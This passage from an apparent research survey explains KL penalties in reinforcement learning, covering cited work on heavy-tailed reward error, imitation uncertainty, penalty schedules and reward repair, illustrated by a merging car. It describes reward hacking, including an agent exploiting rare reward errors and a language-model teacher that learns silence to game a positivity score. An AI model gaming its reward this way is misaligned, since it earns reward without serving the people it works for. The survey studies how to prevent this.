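*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the training reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. With a heavy-tailed error, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet have no higher true value than it does.

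Suppose a fault in the simulator occasionally gives a drive a huge number of points. If the agent triggers an error worth $t$ points in a fraction $10/t$ of its drives, it gains about 10 points per drive on average. The table shows the agent's approximate KL divergence from the clone, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It covers a heavy-tailed case, where the clone gets more than $t$ points from the fault with probability $t^{-3}$, and a light-tailed case, where that probability is $e^{-t}$.

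| Size of error, $t$ | Share of drives | Cost, heavy tail | Cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 | 9.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, gaining 10 points always takes about 10 nats of KL divergence. The divergence needed approaches zero under the heavy tail as the agent exploits larger and rarer errors in the reward, so increasing $\beta$ can't make the penalty outweigh the gain. The agent still drives like the clone on nearly every drive. The theorem therefore describes a reward that rises without benefiting people, but doesn't necessarily harm them.

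The penalty works much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, a true value with no upper limit rises without limit as the penalty gets weaker. Independence is a strong assumption, and they suggest that it fails in practice because answers that a reward model overrates tend to have features people dislike. That failure could explain why Gao and colleagues found that true reward eventually fell.

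Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for responses that the larger model would greatly overrate. Using the best one they found in 1 per cent of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible responses, but it suggests that heavy tails aren't a common cause of failure in present reward models.

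A developer can rule out heavy tails by limiting how large the reward can be. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new problem when the true value also has extremes. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

### What an uncertain clone allows

The reference policy is an imitation of a person, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose a human driver never uses the hard shoulder, but the imitation uses it 1 per cent of the time. An agent that does the same as the imitation has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the driver.

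The difference matters most in new situations. An ideal imitator would consider every computable explanation of the recordings and give simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that the person drives carefully. Another is that the person drives carefully until it first snows, then does whatever earns the most reward. The second starts with less weight because it is more complicated. But if the recordings contain no snow, both explanations predict the same actions, so the second never loses weight relative to the first.

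The agent can exploit this. If the second explanation has a millionth of the total weight, following it after the first snowfall adds at most $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats of divergence in total, however long the agent then drives. Over 1,000 steps, this averages 0.014 nats per step, which would look like very close imitation.

Cohen and colleagues prove that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with limited divergence from the imitator. The limit on divergence depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, not on how safely the person drove. More recordings help only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

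No one can build this ideal imitator, so the researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a large language model. The agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student, while another copy of Mixtral served as the reference policy. The reward measured how positive the student's replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had trouble finding a suitable constant penalty, because a weak one stopped restraining the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning at all. They instead gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

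The agents learned to say nothing, and the student often replied with silence too. An empty reply earned a reward of 0.5. The agents used most of their budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent used little more of it. The 20-nat agent also learned to leave out blank lines so that more replies would fit. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent.

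With a divergence budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do what the reference policy does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly ignore a student even once in 22,000 real conversations, so the reference policy probably sometimes does things that the people it imitated wouldn't do. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were at least as common, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore track the total divergence instead of the average per token.

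The experiment is a clear case of reward conflict, since few people would consider silence good teaching. It doesn't test the part of the theory about extremely capable agents. The silent strategy was also easy to find because the reward was crude.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. Suppose three models put the probability of yielding at 0.9, 0.95 and 1, and the probability of cutting in at 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The cautious policy yields with probability 0.9, never cuts in, and asks for help 10 per cent of the time. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, any limit on the agent's divergence from this policy also limits its divergence from the person's policy by the same amount. Requests for help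 become rarer over time, but no practical version of the method exists yet.

### What closeness costs

The formula for the merge also applies to a bad habit. Suppose the driver brakes late 90 per cent of the time and early 10 per cent of the time, and early braking earns 0.5 points more. At $\beta = 1$, the trained car still brakes late 85 per cent of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 makes it brake early 94 per cent of the time, but also makes it cut in at 94 per cent of merges. A single penalty strength can't correct the late braking and also preserve the habit of not cutting in, because the two habits differ only in what people think of them.

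In the pandemic simulation, the penalty greatly limited how much the agent improved. With the penalty on states and actions, the agent scored −11.17, only slightly better than the reference policy's −12.26, while an agent trained on the true reward scored −2.65. Wołczyk and colleagues found with kickstarting that a penalty can also prevent learning altogether if the old policy is poor at the start of the task.

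An overconfident clone makes this worse. If steering angles follow a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, moving the mean by $\Delta$ produces a KL divergence of $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats. Correcting the clone by 2 degrees therefore produces a divergence of 2 nats if $\sigma$ is 1 degree, but 200 nats if it is 0.1 degrees. A clone trained on few recordings can be very confident in states where it has little evidence. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) attributes slow or failed learning to KL penalties that become very large in this way.

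It's also unclear how much more an explicit penalty helps than stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at the same KL divergence, penalties raised the training reward but not the true reward.

### When is it safe to relax the penalty?

Some developers start with a strong penalty and lower $\beta$ as training continues. Others keep $\beta$ fixed but periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL, which uses the second method. Its developers found that training language models on correct answers stalls after a few hundred steps because the growing divergence from a fixed reference policy eventually dominates the objective.

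Replacing the reference policy amounts to lowering $\beta$. After the first stage, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$. If this becomes the new reference, the second stage multiplies it by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ again. After $k$ stages,

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{k\,r(a)/\beta}$$

which is the solution for a single stage with strength $\beta/k$. With $\beta = 1$, the car at the merge cuts in 15.5 per cent of the time after one stage, 45 per cent after four and 94 per cent after ten. Each stage looks cautious, but together they remove most of the protection against reward conflict.

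*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this equivalence. The reward model's scores were roughly what the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with replacements than in a single stage. The paper suggests that the difference comes from the path training takes, since the formula describes only the end point. Relaxing the penalty gradually may therefore work better than using a weak one from the start, although this is a single result on language models.

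Replacing the reference policy at each stage also risks losing behaviour that doesn't affect the reward. In the formula, this behaviour survives any number of stages, but updates to a real network can erode it by accident, and the next reference policy then includes the damage. Lowering $\beta$ while keeping the original clone as the reference still leaves a penalty that pulls the agent back toward the clone.

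When the developer can justifiably relax the penalty depends on why it was there. If it protected the agent from an untrained critic, the developer can relax it once the critic is accurate. If it protected skills the agent wasn't yet practising, the developer can relax it once the agent uses those skills regularly and they earn reward. The fading penalty on the best NetHack agent fits this pattern.

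Better evidence about the reward can justify relaxing a penalty that makes up for what the reward omits. Longer training alone can't, because it doesn't make the reward more complete. In Laidlaw and colleagues' theory, the required penalty strength is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the reward and the true objective. Raising $r$ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers this factor from 0.8 to 0.44. A developer could raise $r$ by adding a missing quality to the reward, then check the new correlation against human judgements. The correlation describes only the states that the reference policy visits, so the developer would need to check it again after replacing that policy.

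Automatic schedules don't provide this check if they rely on the reward. Haldar and colleagues' method, for example, relaxes its cloning loss when the critic assigns a higher value to the agent's own actions than to the clone's. That makes sense if the reward is right. At the merge, however, the critic would correctly assign a higher value to cutting in because it earns more reward, and the method would relax the loss just when people needed it.

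### Changing the objective instead

Repairing the reward deals with conflict directly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. The method trains an agent on the current reward, collects feedback on whether the agent's behaviour or a reference policy's is better, then adjusts the reward and repeats. When the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse behaviour instead of raising it for the better one, because hand-written rewards often give too much reward to behaviour the designer didn't foresee.

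On a set of reward-hacking tasks, this method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. A KL penalty needs a reference policy worth staying close to, but this method uses the reference policy only as a contrast, so it doesn't have to be good. However, in these experiments a program made the comparisons from the true reward with some random error, and real people may be less consistent.

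At the merge, suppose people's comparisons lower the reward for cutting in from 1.5 to 0.9. At $\beta = 0.1$, the car then cuts in 4 per cent of the time, less often than the human driver. Once the reward ranks the actions correctly, weakening the penalty moves the car towards what people want. Some penalty may still be useful because a learned correction also has errors.

A second option is to leave the reward out, as Peng and colleagues did when they trained robots from interventions alone. This avoids conflict with a native reward, but people must then correct every fault.

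A third option is to use the reward only as a constraint on serious failures. The agent stays as close as possible to the clone while keeping the expected rate of failures below a limit $\delta$:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \le \delta$$

Here $c(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to a failure. The solution has a familiar form:

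$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{-\lambda c(a)}$$

If the clone already meets the limit, $\lambda$ is 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is just large enough to meet it.

Suppose yielding leads to 1 crash per 1,000 merges and cutting in leads to 20. The clone, which cuts in 10 per cent of the time, averages 2.9. If the limit is 2, the car cuts in only 5.3 per cent of the time. If the limit is 3, it keeps driving like the clone. The time saved by cutting in affects neither result, so the car has no incentive to hurry. Actions with equal crash risk also stay in the same proportions as in human driving.

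The constraint corrects only faults that cause failures. It leaves others, such as braking late but safely, and won't make the car better than the driver it imitates in other ways. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights. This is less of a problem for crashes, which people can easily recognise, than for comfort or courtesy. A limit of one crash per million drives is also hard to check, because doing so requires millions of drives or a good way to find dangerous situations.

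The evidence for this approach is indirect. The closest test is a driving study by Lu and colleagues, in which the cars gave up some progress for safety. But the study gave the safety reward a fixed weight instead of setting a limit on failures. With a limit, developers could choose an acceptable failure rate directly, and training would not push the agent to give up more progress once it had reached that rate.
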